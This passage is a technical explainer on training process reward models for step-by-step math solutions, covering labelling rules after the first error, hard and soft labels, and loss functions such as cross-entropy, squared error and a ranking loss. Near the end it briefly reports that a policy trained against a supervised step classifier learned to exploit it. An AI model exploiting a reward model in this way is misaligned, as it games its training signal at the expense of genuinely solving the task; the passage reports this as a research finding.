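The lowest mean doesn't show that stopping at the first error is best, because the three rows use the same scores with different labels. The choice of label matters because it determines which way training moves a step's logit. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is the score minus the label. For step 5, this is 0.40 if the step counts as wrong, so training lowers the logit, and −0.60 if it counts as correct, so training raises it.

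Combining datasets with different rules causes trouble. Suppose half of the steps like step 5 come from a dataset that marks them wrong and half from one that marks them correct. The score that minimises the loss on these steps is then 0.5, which gives no information about any of them.

### Reasons to stop at the first error

Lightman and colleagues deliberately stopped labeling at the first error, partly to keep their comparison with outcome supervision simple. Process labels that stop there give only one more piece of information than outcome labels, the position of the first error. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage.

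The other reason for stopping at the first error was the amount of labelling work. If a program can't check a problem's answer, a person can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it, so labelling up to the first error takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. Most MATH problems have answers that a program can check, but Lightman and colleagues expected such answers to be less common in more complex fields.

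Zhang and colleagues at Qwen had a different reason for stopping at the first error. They labelled steps with rollouts and, as a precaution, removed every step after the first one labelled 0. They reasoned that the validity of later steps no longer matters and that keeping them might confuse the model. In the example, a classifier that missed the error in step 4 would learn from step 5 that a correct piece of algebra is wrong.

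*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives a similar example from logic. A model simplifying an expression drops parentheses in its second step, which changes the order of operations. Several later steps are valid for the altered expression but not for the original. The researchers cut every solution after its first wrong step, so their data contains no later steps like these. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also defines its labels by the position of the first error, because the correctness of later steps may be ambiguous.

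### What the classifier learns if labels stop

Stopping gives the step scores a precise meaning. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the share of correct labels among steps that look the same to the model. If 90 out of 100 such steps are correct, the best score is 0.90. When labels stop at the first error, step $t$ has a label only if all the steps before it are correct, so the classifier learns this share only from solutions with no earlier error. Writing $c_t = 1$ for a correct step, $x$ for the problem and $y_{1:t}$ for the text of the first $t$ steps, an ideally trained classifier gives

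$$s_t = P(c_t = 1 \mid c_1 = \dots = c_{t-1} = 1,\; x,\; y_{1:t})$$

This is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. The chain rule of probability says that the chance of several events all happening is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. For a solution with $T$ steps,

$$P(\text{every step is correct}) \approx s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_T$$

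So the product rule doesn't require errors in different steps to be independent. The conditioning already accounts for any dependence between them.

The formula is approximate even with ideal training, because each score uses only the text up to its own step. For example, the version of step 5 that says "But 7/14 isn't 2/5" is strong evidence against step 4, but the score of step 4 doesn't take it into account. An exact calculation would use the whole solution to judge every step.

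Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build their classifier around this conditional probability. They define $h(t)$ as the chance that the solution first goes wrong at step $t$, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. Statisticians use the same quantity, called a hazard rate, to study survival times. The chance of getting through $t$ steps without an error is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big)$$

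If the step score is $1 - h(k)$, the running products of the first four scores in the running example are 0.95, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.24. The probability that the first error is at step 4 is 0.80 × 0.70, or about 0.56. A training loss can also use this probability directly.

*Linking Process to Outcome* defines a wrong state as one from which a solution can no longer reach the right answer, which differs slightly from the definition of going wrong that PRM800K's labellers used. A solution that made the mistake in step 4 and corrected it in step 5 would never enter a wrong state. $S(T)$ is therefore the probability that the final answer is right, and the reasoning may still contain an error.

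Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared their classifier with an ordinary PRM trained on the same data, using 500 MATH problems. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 128 candidate solutions per problem, the classifier picked a correct solution for 56.6% of the problems, compared with 54.6% for the ordinary PRM. With eight candidates, it did slightly worse than the ordinary PRM, at 53.0% compared with 54.2%. They changed the whole training objective, so we can't tell from these results how much the choice of labelled steps contributed.

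### Scores after the first error are untrained

A classifier trained this way has seen no labels on steps that follow a wrong step, except where the labelling missed the error. Its score of 0.40 for step 5 of the example is therefore a guess about a kind of input that was absent from its training data, and a different training run could easily give 0.10 or 0.99.

Whether untrained scores after the first error matter depends on how people use the scores. ProcessBench uses the first score below the cut-off, so later scores have no effect if the classifier catches the first error. Taking the minimum is also fairly safe, because a high score on a later step can't raise it above the 0.30 at step 4. The product is less safe, because it would rise from about 0.10 to 0.24 if step 5 scored 0.99 instead of 0.40. Using only the last score would be worst, since a solution with an obvious mistake in the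 middle could get 0.99.

The lawn-flamingo solution may show this effect, since Qwen's classifier gave high scores to both steps after the error. One might expect this if Qwen trained the released model on data cut after the first error, as Zhang and colleagues did in their early experiments.

Users can avoid most of the problem by ignoring every score after the first one below the cut-off. In the example, they would multiply only the first four scores and get 0.24. The correct solution from earlier in the report, with a product of 0.69, would still rank higher.

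### Marking every later step as wrong

Uesato and colleagues gave a negative label to the first incorrect step and every step after it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) does the same for a PRM trained on artificial word problems, using a parser to find the first mistake in each solution.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) justifies this rule. Like the argument for stopping at the first error, it starts from the problem that later steps inherit the error, which leaves their own correctness poorly defined. It therefore labels the partial solution up to each step rather than the step by itself. The label at step 5, for example, marks whether steps 1 to 5 contain an error. If an earlier step was wrong, they do, and so does every longer version of that partial solution.

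The score at step $t$ now estimates the chance that all of the first $t$ steps are correct, which is the running product from the previous derivation. A classifier consistent with the example's conditional scores would output 0.95, 0.88, 0.80, 0.24 and 0.10. The last score covers the whole solution, as it does when scores estimate eventual success, so the scores don't need to be multiplied. A rise from one step to the next would make sense only if the new step were evidence that an earlier doubtful step was correct.

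Labelling the first error and every later step as "wrong" trains the classifier at every position, so its scores after an error aren't arbitrary. The rule needs only the position of the first error, so labellers can stop there and the remaining labels can be filled in automatically. But these extra labels add no new information about the later steps. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 4, the rule produces 17 "wrong" labels, and 16 of them only repeat that an error has already happened. This also increases the share of "wrong" labels in the data. The classifier can predict most of them by tracking whether an error has already occurred, so they don't train it to tell a second error from valid algebra.

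Marking later steps wrong because of an earlier mistake can also distort measurements. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had people label 8,509 steps from AI assistants that use tools such as search engines. Under its rule, a step that depends on an earlier mistake is also wrong, until the assistant corrects the mistake or moves to a separate part of the task. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models tested as assistants, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on hard tasks, so fewer steps came after its mistakes and were labeled wrong.

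### Reasons to label every step

Labeling only up to the first error discards the steps after it. This loses one step when a five-step solution goes wrong at step 4, but it can lose many more in the long solutions of recent reasoning models, which try an approach, check it and often start again. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 13 steps per solution on MATH problems and 26 on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. If a 26-step solution goes wrong at step 4, 22 steps are left without a label.

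Steps after the first error may contain new mistakes. A classifier trained only on steps up to the first error hasn't been trained to find later ones, which matters to someone who wants to correct a whole solution. Later steps may also fix the original mistake. A solution that corrects step 4 and reaches the right answer, 14, is usually worth keeping, but taking the product or minimum of the step scores gives it a low overall score because of step 4.

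Yang and colleagues tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. The first set had no wrong steps. Solutions in the second contained errors and then corrected them. A PRM had to recognise each solution as correct:

| PRM | No wrong steps | Errors, then corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

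These drops are failures only if a corrected solution should count as correct. The task in ProcessBench is to find the first error, so flagging the same solutions would be right there.

The classifier trained on Math-Shepherd drops the most, even though that dataset labels every step. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues ran rollouts from every step, including those after an error. This avoids the argument about step 5, because the label depends on whether any rollout starting from "So x = 7" corrects the mistake and reaches 14. Labels after the first error weren't enough for this classifier to handle corrections. One likely reason is that its training solutions came from older 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which rarely correct themselves.

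Yang and colleagues therefore collected solutions that do contain corrections and labelled their steps with two rules. A step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without fixing it or starting a new approach ("error propagation"). It is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach ("error cessation"). These rules give the labels in the last column of the first table above.

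They put the rules into an LLM judge's prompt. Judging every step this way seems to need a strong model. When people checked both the verdict and the explanation, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was right on 96.3% of steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 72.6% and GPT-4o on 66.8%.

### Does labelling later steps help?

*Beyond the First Error* includes a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues trained one classifier on all the steps of their solutions and another on the same solutions cut after the first error. The cut data had fewer labels, so they trained a third classifier on cut solutions with enough extra ones to match the number of labels in the full data. Each classifier then picked among solutions to 500 MATH problems:

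| Solutions per problem | Cut at first error | Cut, with extra solutions | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| 16 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Labelling all steps gained 0.2 to 2.2 points when the solutions were the same. The advantage disappeared when the number of labels was the same, with averages over the four rows of 78.5% for all steps and 78.6% for the cut data with extra solutions. On AIME 2024, the classifier trained on all steps beat the one trained on the cut data with extra solutions by 3.3 to 6.6 points, but that is a difference of only one or two of the competition's 30 problems.

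The test may have favoured the classifier trained on all steps, because Yang and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of the last step. The other two classifiers were trained only on steps up to the first error, so they had not learned to score the last step of a solution that goes wrong early. They still performed about as well on MATH. It would be fairer to rank solutions by the product of the step scores for these two and by the last score for the classifier trained on all steps, though the product would reject solutions that correct an earlier error.

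So a label after the first error seems to be about as useful as a label from a new solution, and the choice depends mostly on the money and time each takes. An LLM judge that reads the whole solution can label the later steps at little extra expense, which saves generating more solutions. Human labellers may need more time for a long, confused ending than for the beginning of a new solution.

Yang and colleagues also tested their full classifier on the individual steps of 800 solutions. Its ordinary F1 on these steps (not ProcessBench F1) was 82.8, compared with 75.8 for a classifier they trained on PRM800K. Only 64.0% of the steps that the PRM800K classifier accepted were correct, compared with 85.0% for theirs. One would expect a classifier to accept too many steps if its scores after an error are untrained, but the labelling rule can't be the whole explanation, because two classifiers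 trained on Math-Shepherd, which has labels on every step, erred in opposite directions. One accepted nearly every correct step along with many wrong ones, while the other rejected most of the correct steps. The test labels also followed Yang and colleagues' own rules, which gave their classifier an advantage.

Evidence from tool use is mixed. Fan and colleagues prompted language models to label the steps of eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, and used the labels to help pick an attempt. Their rule carries errors over to dependent steps, and they compared it with judging each step independently. Independent judging raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but lowered it from 64.2% to 50.9% with the reasoning version of the same model and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Fan and colleagues suggest that carrying errors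 over helps if the judge is good enough to trace which steps depend on the mistake. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the differences are two, seven and three questions. The judges were prompted models, and a trained step classifier might behave differently.

### Neutral labels and the rules of PRM800K

Correct steps can be ambiguous too. PRM800K has a neutral label for steps such as "We need to find the numerator", which is true but gets no closer to the answer. As Lightman and colleagues summarise the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative, so a true statement can get a negative label if it depends on a calculation that is hard to check.

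Labellers saw the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards a single method. To join the project, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of labelling and removed people whose labelling quality fell too far.

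The stopping rule began with the second phase of labelling. In the first phase, labellers rated several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all of them were negative. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or a neutral one if none was positive, so it never continued from a known mistake. But many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, labellers read finished solutions, continuing past neutral steps but stopping at the first negative one.

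Lightman and colleagues' scoring variants showed that whether neutral steps count as correct makes little difference when picking among finished solutions. Wang and colleagues also report in *Math-Shepherd* that two classes and three worked about equally well. The choice may matter more when the scores guide a search, because a process that accepts every harmless step can go on for a long time without solving the problem, as the first phase of PRM800K showed.

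Neutral steps are also hard to recognise. Fan and colleagues use the label for reasonable actions that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable. The two models whose errors they examined in detail did worse on neutral steps than on correct or wrong ones, and often labelled them correct. A step classifier can't use evidence from later steps, but Fan and colleagues point out that the value of a neutral step may become clear only later, for example when the assistant uses something it found.

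Developers who convert PRM800K to two classes need to be careful with neutral steps. If a solution is labeled positive, neutral, positive, negative, counting neutral as correct gives 1, 1, 1, 0, which still stops at the first 0. Counting it as wrong gives 1, 0, 1, 0, so the third step has a label even though a "wrong" step comes before it, and the product of the scores no longer has its simple meaning. Developers who don't want to count neutral steps as correct can leave them in the text and mask their labels, so the classifier reads them but doesn't learn a score for them.

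## Training losses

Every example so far has used binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for step classifiers. Developers have also tried squared error and losses that link the scores of a solution's steps. These losses differ in their ideal score (the score that minimizes average loss) and in their gradient, which determines how far an update moves the logit.

### Cross-entropy

For a step with score $s$ and label $c$, the loss is

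$$L_{CE} = -c\log s - (1-c)\log(1-s)$$

Both terms count when the label is soft, whereas a hard label makes one of them zero. If five of eight rollouts from a step reach the right answer, $c$ is 0.625, and a score of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.93. The loss is lowest at a score of 0.625, where it is still 0.66. A training curve for soft labels can therefore level off far above zero even when the scores are ideal.

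The gradient with respect to the logit $z$ is the product of two rates, how fast the loss changes with the score and how fast the sigmoid changes the score with the logit:

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z} = \frac{s-c}{s(1-s)} \times s(1-s) = s-c$$

The ideal score is therefore the average label of similar steps, whether the labels are hard or soft. A single soft label of 5/8 gives the same gradient as the average gradient from eight hard labels, five of them 1 and three of them 0.

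The usual hard Monte Carlo label is different, because it is 1 if *any* rollout succeeds. If each of eight independent rollouts succeeds with probability $v$, the label is 1 with probability $1-(1-v)^8$, and this becomes the ideal score:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Ideal score, soft labels | Ideal score, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
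| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.9996 |

With hard labels, a cut-off of 0.5 therefore accepts any step from which more than about 8% of rollouts succeed, whereas with soft labels it accepts only steps from which more than half succeed.

### Squared error

Squared error is $(s-c)^2$. If $\bar c$ is the average label of similar steps, the average loss is

$$(s-\bar c)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

The variance doesn't depend on the score, so the loss is lowest at $s = \bar c$, the same ideal score as for cross-entropy. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proves more generally that the best prediction under squared error is the expected target given everything the model has read so far.

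The two losses still train a classifier differently. In the gradient of squared error, the sigmoid's factor doesn't cancel:

$$\frac{\partial L_{SE}}{\partial z} = 2(s-c)\,s(1-s)$$

For a step with label 0, the gradients are:

| Score | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

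Squared error corrects the score of a step labeled incorrect most strongly when that score is about two thirds, and hardly at all when the classifier is almost certain that the step is correct. If the score of step 4 in the running example were 0.99, cross-entropy would push its logit down about 50 times as hard as squared error would. The weaker correction is a disadvantage unless the label is wrong, in which case it helps.

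Cross-entropy also penalises overconfidence more than squared error does. Suppose 90% of similar steps are correct, so the ideal score is 0.9. Scores of 0.99 and 0.81 are equally far from 0.9, and either one raises the average squared error by 0.008 above its minimum. Average cross-entropy rises above its minimum by 0.14 for a score of 0.99 but by only 0.03 for 0.81.

Some developers leave out the sigmoid and compare the raw output with the label. The gradient is then $2(z-c)$, which doesn't vanish, but the output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it no longer works directly as a probability.

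*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) compares the two losses directly. Li and Li fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on Math-Shepherd with each loss, using the same hard labels. They then used the classifiers to pick among 8 to 128 solutions from three policies, on 500 MATH problems and on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Cross-entropy did better in 28 of the 30 comparisons, by an average of 1.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM-Plus.

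### Hard against soft labels

In the best-known comparison of hard and soft labels, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen labelled 3 million solutions with eight rollouts per step, then trained one classifier on hard labels and another on soft labels. They repeated the training on the 1.5 million solutions for which the rollouts and an LLM judge agreed on where the first error was.

| Training data | Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
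|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million solutions | hard | 40.2 | 65.4% |
| 3 million solutions | soft | 40.2 | 65.4% |
| 1.5 million after filtering | hard | 66.5 | 67.2% |
| 1.5 million after filtering | soft | 49.3 | 65.4% |

Only the classifier trained on filtered data with hard labels beat majority voting, which reached 66.2%. Before filtering, the hard-label and soft-label classifiers tied on ProcessBench. They also averaged 40.2 each in the team's preliminary trials and were within 0.6 points of each other on all four subsets, so the averages weren't hiding larger differences.

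Zhang and colleagues think that noise in the unfiltered labels hid the difference. They argue that soft labels did worse once that noise was gone because a step is either correct or not, so a label that describes what might happen later adds noise. They also argue that labels well below 1 on correct steps make it harder for the classifier to separate correct steps from wrong ones, and that eight rollouts are too few for a precise fraction.

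The filter probably helped hard labels more than soft ones, because it checked the location of the first error, which is where hard labels change from 1 to 0. A correct step that passed the filter could still have a soft label anywhere from 1/8 to 1, depending on how hard the rest of the problem was for the policy. Filtering therefore removed many wrong hard labels but left most of this variation in the soft labels.

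However, the experiment changed the loss along with the labels. Zhang and colleagues describe training with cross-entropy on hard labels and squared error on soft labels. If the squared error was applied after a sigmoid, its gradient would be small when the classifier confidently disagreed with a label. This could produce the same pattern even if hard and soft labels were equally good, because it would limit the effect of wrong labels before filtering and slow learning afterwards.

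Li and Li's results suggest the size of this effect. With eight solutions per problem, cross-entropy beat squared error by 0.4 to 2.2 points on the same labels. The gap after filtering in the Qwen experiment was 1.8 points, so the choice of loss alone could explain it. There is no such estimate for the 17-point gap in F1, because Li and Li published two months before ProcessBench appeared.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments separates the two factors better. They kept hard labels but raised the number of successful rollouts needed to call a step correct, using the 3 million unfiltered solutions:

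| Successful rollouts needed, out of 8 | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | 65.5% |
| 3 | 39.0 | 65.0% |
| 5 | 36.6 | 64.9% |
| 7 | 33.6 | 64.6% |
| 8 | 29.5 | 64.4% |

F1 fell by almost 11 points under a stricter rule, which marks more correct steps on difficult problems as wrong. This drop supports the first of the team's two reasons, since the labels stayed hard throughout. The labels therefore probably caused a good part of the 17-point gap. Training on soft labels with cross-entropy would show how much, and requires only a change of loss function.

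### When soft labels are the better choice

Soft labels make sense when the score should mean the chance of success. Suppose a search procedure has to choose between two next steps, and a quarter of the policy's rollouts succeed from one while all succeed from the other. The ideal scores are 0.25 and 1.00 with soft labels, but 0.90 and 1.00 with hard labels, and a small error in the classifier could hide that smaller difference.

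Having only eight rollouts per step matters less when the score is meant to predict the final answer. When the true chance of success is 0.5, the fraction of eight rollouts that succeed typically misses it by about 0.18, but it is right on average, so the errors tend to cancel out over many similar steps. Zhang and colleagues add that more rollouts wouldn't remove those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Those rollouts are a problem for a classifier of step correctness, but a score that predicts the final answer should count them as successes.

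Neither of the Qwen team's tests suited such a score, because ProcessBench tests step correctness and the team's best-of-8 test multiplied the step scores. A fairer test would rank solutions by the last step's score, or check how well the step scores predict whether new rollouts succeed.

Li and Li's results with fractional labels are not encouraging, though. They trained a classifier with squared error on values estimated by tree search, which explores many continuations of each partial solution. On MATH, it did worse than a classifier trained with squared error on hard labels in 12 of 15 comparisons. Half of its training solutions also came from the search, so the labels weren't the only difference. Li and Li suggest that the search's complicated definition of value and bias in its estimates may explain the worse results.

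### Ranking the steps of a solution

Cross-entropy adds up a separate loss for each step. The classifier reads the earlier steps, but the loss on step 4 doesn't depend on the score of step 3. Li and Li argue that this ignores how the steps relate to each other, and they propose the Process Q-value Model (PQM), which is trained to rank the steps of a solution correctly.

They define the value of a step, $Q_t$, as the logit of the chance that the solution ends in the right answer:

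$$Q_t = \sigma^{-1}\big(P(\text{right answer} \mid x, y_{1:t})\big)$$

They then assume an ideal policy. Such a policy is much more likely to follow a correct step with a right step than a wrong one, and it reaches the right answer more often from a correct partial solution than from a flawed one.

An order follows from this. Suppose that step 2 of a solution is correct and 90% of its continuations have a correct step 3. The right answer follows in 80% of cases after a correct step 3 and in 10% after a wrong one. The chance of success after step 2 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73, and a correct step 3 raises it to 0.80. Each correct step leaves one less opportunity to go wrong, so the values rise. Each further wrong step leaves one less opportunity to recover, so the values fall. For the running example, where $Q_0$ is the value before any step, the order is

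$$Q_5 < Q_4 \ll Q_0 < Q_1 < Q_2 < Q_3$$

Li and Li checked this on 256 solutions by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct complete each partial solution 32 times. The success rate moved in the predicted directions and was generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after wrong ones.

The loss compares each correct step with the earlier correct steps and with all the wrong ones. If $C$ is the list of correct steps $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and $W$ is the set of wrong steps, it is

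$$L_{PQM} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

The term for $t = 0$ uses $Q_0$, which is fixed at 0. Each fraction is a softmax. The loss adds the margin $\zeta$ to the logits of the wrong steps, so with $\zeta = 4$, a wrong step whose logit is 4 lower than a correct step's counts equally in the softmax. This pushes the model toward a wide gap between the logits of correct and wrong steps.

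The gradient on a step's logit is the sum of its softmax shares over all the terms that include it, minus 1 if the step is correct. Here are the gradients for the running example before averaging, with step 5 labelled wrong. A negative gradient raises the logit:

| Step | Score | Label | Cross-entropy | Squared error | PQM, margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.37 |
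| 2 | 0.93 | 1 | −0.07 | −0.009 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.018 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.126 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.192 | 1.80 |

Cross-entropy barely changes the scores of the first three steps. PQM's loss raises step 3's score the most, because it is the lowest of the three and should be the highest.

The ranking loss has no ideal score in the sense used above. It depends only on the differences between logits, with $Q_0$ held fixed, and it decreases as correctly ordered logits move further apart. It does not tie $\sigma(Q)$ to how often steps with that score are correct or lead to the right answer.

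One of Li and Li's examples shows the effect. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$ in seven steps and made a sign error in step 4. The two classifiers gave these scores:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (first error) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.916 | 0.882 | 0.848 | 0.628 | 0.584 | 0.489 | 0.399 |
| PQM | 0.424 | 0.487 | 0.482 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

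With a cut-off of 0.5, the cross-entropy classifier would flag step 6, two steps after the error, and PQM would flag step 1, which contains no error. The cross-entropy classifier would find the error only with a cut-off between 0.63 and 0.85, while PQM would find it with any cut-off from 0.005 to 0.42.

Li and Li also criticize cross-entropy because its scores fall from 0.916 to 0.848 over three correct steps, even though the chance of success should rise. This is a fault only if the score is meant to be the chance of success. If it is the probability that the solution contains no error so far, it should tend to fall, because each new step could contain an error.

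### Tests of the ranking loss

PQM with a margin of 4 beat cross-entropy for all three policies. On MATH, the average gain across five settings for the number of solutions per problem was 2.3 points for MetaMath-Mistral-7B, 2.1 for MuggleMath-13B and 6.1 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The paper's headline figure of 11.6 points is the largest single gap, where PQM scored 51.4% and cross-entropy 39.8% with a margin of 2 and 128 solutions from the Llama model. Cross-entropy did unusually badly there, scoring only 2.4 points above the 37.4% accuracy of a single solution from that model. PQM was also better at guiding a search over next steps, raising accuracy from 26.4% to 31.6% with one small policy and from 24.2% to 29.2% with another.

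The variants of the loss show which parts matter. These are the results on MATH with 128 solutions per problem:

| Loss | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQM, margin 0 | 36.4% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| PQM, margin 2 | 43.8% | 37.4% | 50.4% |
| PQM, margin 4 | 44.6% | 37.4% | 48.2% |
| PQM, margin 16 | 39.2% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Margin 4, wrong steps also ranked | 40.2% | 34.8% | 46.0% |
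| Margin 4, first wrong step only | 40.8% | 38.6% | 49.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 42.0% | 37.0% | 39.8% |

The ranking loss without a margin did worse than cross-entropy for two of the three policies, so much of PQM's advantage seems to come from the margin rather than from the order of the correct steps. The comparison is slightly unfair to PQM, because Li and Li trained the PQM variants on about 390,000 of the 440,000 solutions and the cross-entropy classifier on all of them.

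Ranking the wrong steps against each other lowered accuracy for all three policies, although the theory requires it. Li and Li attribute this to the labels, since datasets of this kind often mark every step after the first error as wrong without checking it. Dropping every wrong step after the first lowered accuracy for one policy and raised it slightly for the other two, which fits the earlier finding that labels after the first error add little.

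The amount of training data mattered more than the loss. Classifiers trained with either loss on a quarter or half of the training set did worse than random selection. When choosing among 128 solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, they picked a correct one for only 18% to 20% of the problems, while a random pick would have been correct 24.4% of the time. Such poor results are surprising for training sets of 100,000 solutions or more, so something other than the loss may have limited these runs.

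### The likelihood of the first error

Instead of ranking the steps, a loss can treat the solution as one prediction, the position of its first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* computes the probability of each position $j$ from the step scores, as in the earlier calculation with hazard rates:

$$p(j) = (1-s_j)\prod_{t<j}s_t$$

For a solution without an error, it is the product of all the step scores. The loss is $-\log p(j)$ at the true position. The scores of the running example give these probabilities:

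| Position of the first error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.088 | 0.557 | 0.143 | 0.095 |

The true position is step 4, so the loss is $-\log 0.557$, or 0.586. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so this equals the sum of the cross-entropy losses of the first four steps. The loss is therefore cross-entropy with labels that stop at the first error. Its gradient is $s_t - 1$ for each step before the error, $s_j$ for the error and zero for every later step. The ideal score is the same conditional probability as for those labels.

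The likelihood adds up the losses of a solution's steps, while many implementations average them. With averaging, a step in a 20-step solution counts a quarter as much as a step in a five-step solution. With a sum, every labelled step counts the same, but a batch of long solutions produces larger gradients. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* therefore fills each processor's batch with 80 steps rather than a fixed number of solutions.

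The probabilities can also be used to locate an error by picking the most likely position instead of the first step that scores below a cut-off. The two methods can disagree. If all five steps score 0.60, a cut-off of 0.5 finds no error. But the probability of no error is only 0.08, and the most likely position is step 1, with a probability of 0.40.

Writing the loss in terms of positions is most useful when there are no labels. The paper's unsupervised version asks a language model how plausible each position is, by placing "+" after the steps before it and "−" after the step itself and adding up the log-probabilities of these marks. Call this sum $S(j)$. The classifier proposes positions according to its own $p(j)$, and training raises

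$$\mathbb{E}_{j \sim p}\,[S(j)] + \gamma H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more positions, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. If the language model judged each solution separately, the ideal $p(j)$ would be proportional to $e^{S(j)/\gamma}$. If its probabilities were those in the table above, setting $\gamma = 3$, as the paper does, would lower the ideal probability of step 4 from 0.557 to 0.27, so the scores would be less confident by design.

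In practice, the language model judges about 13 solutions together, with the proposed marks for earlier solutions in its context. This makes the entropy weight $\gamma$ important. With $\gamma = 1$, the classifier's probabilities collapsed onto single positions within 400 updates, and with $\gamma = 9$ they stayed almost uniform.

The resulting classifier averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. The researchers also trained a supervised classifier on human labels, using the same backbone and solutions. In a best-of-8 test on three benchmarks, the unsupervised classifier scored 60.1% and the supervised one 60.0%. When the classifiers served as rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy learned to exploit the supervised one within 50 iterations, while training with the unsupervised one ran to the end without such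 exploitation.

### Consistency between successive scores

If a score predicts the final outcome, the score after step 3 should equal the average of the possible scores after step 4, because any predictable rise or fall should already be included in the earlier score. Nikulkov at Meta uses this idea to train reward models whose output is meaningful at every token, even though only whole responses are labeled.

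The starting point is a reward model trained on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The standard loss is $-\log\sigma(r^w - r^l)$, where $r^w$ and $r^l$ are the outputs at the last tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. Nikulkov adds two squared errors for each response, where $r_k$ is the output at token $k$ and $K$ is the last token:

$$L_{LA} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \text{SG}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{sm} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \text{SG}[r_k]\big)^2$$

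The first loss moves every output towards the final one, and the second moves it towards the next one. SG ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the target as a constant, so only the earlier output moves towards the later one, which is based on more of the text. For both losses, the ideal output is the expected final reward. The losses correspond to the two standard ways of training a value model in reinforcement learning, from the final result and from the next prediction.

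The second loss would be 0.371 for the step scores in the running example, with 0.360 coming from the drop between steps 3 and 4. Training would lower the score of step 3 from 0.90 towards 0.30, even though step 3 is correct. This is reasonable if the score is meant to predict success, because other solutions that continue correctly from the same point pull it back up. But an error in step 4 is not evidence against step 3, so lowering the score is a mistake if it is meant to judge correctness. Consistency training therefore suits value-like scores and conflicts with labels that mark each step as correct or wrong.

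Adding the extra losses makes intermediate outputs much more informative. Nikulkov tested how accurately a model could predict which of two responses people preferred from only the first half of each. With Llama 3.1 8B, the extra losses raised accuracy from 51.1%, close to chance, to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same (92.6% before, 92.5% after). The extra losses need small weights. With the first loss alone, a weight of 0.01 left accuracy on complete responses at 92.7%, but a weight of 1 reduced it to 72.8%. The intermediate outputs only approximate the expected final reward, with larger errors early in a response.

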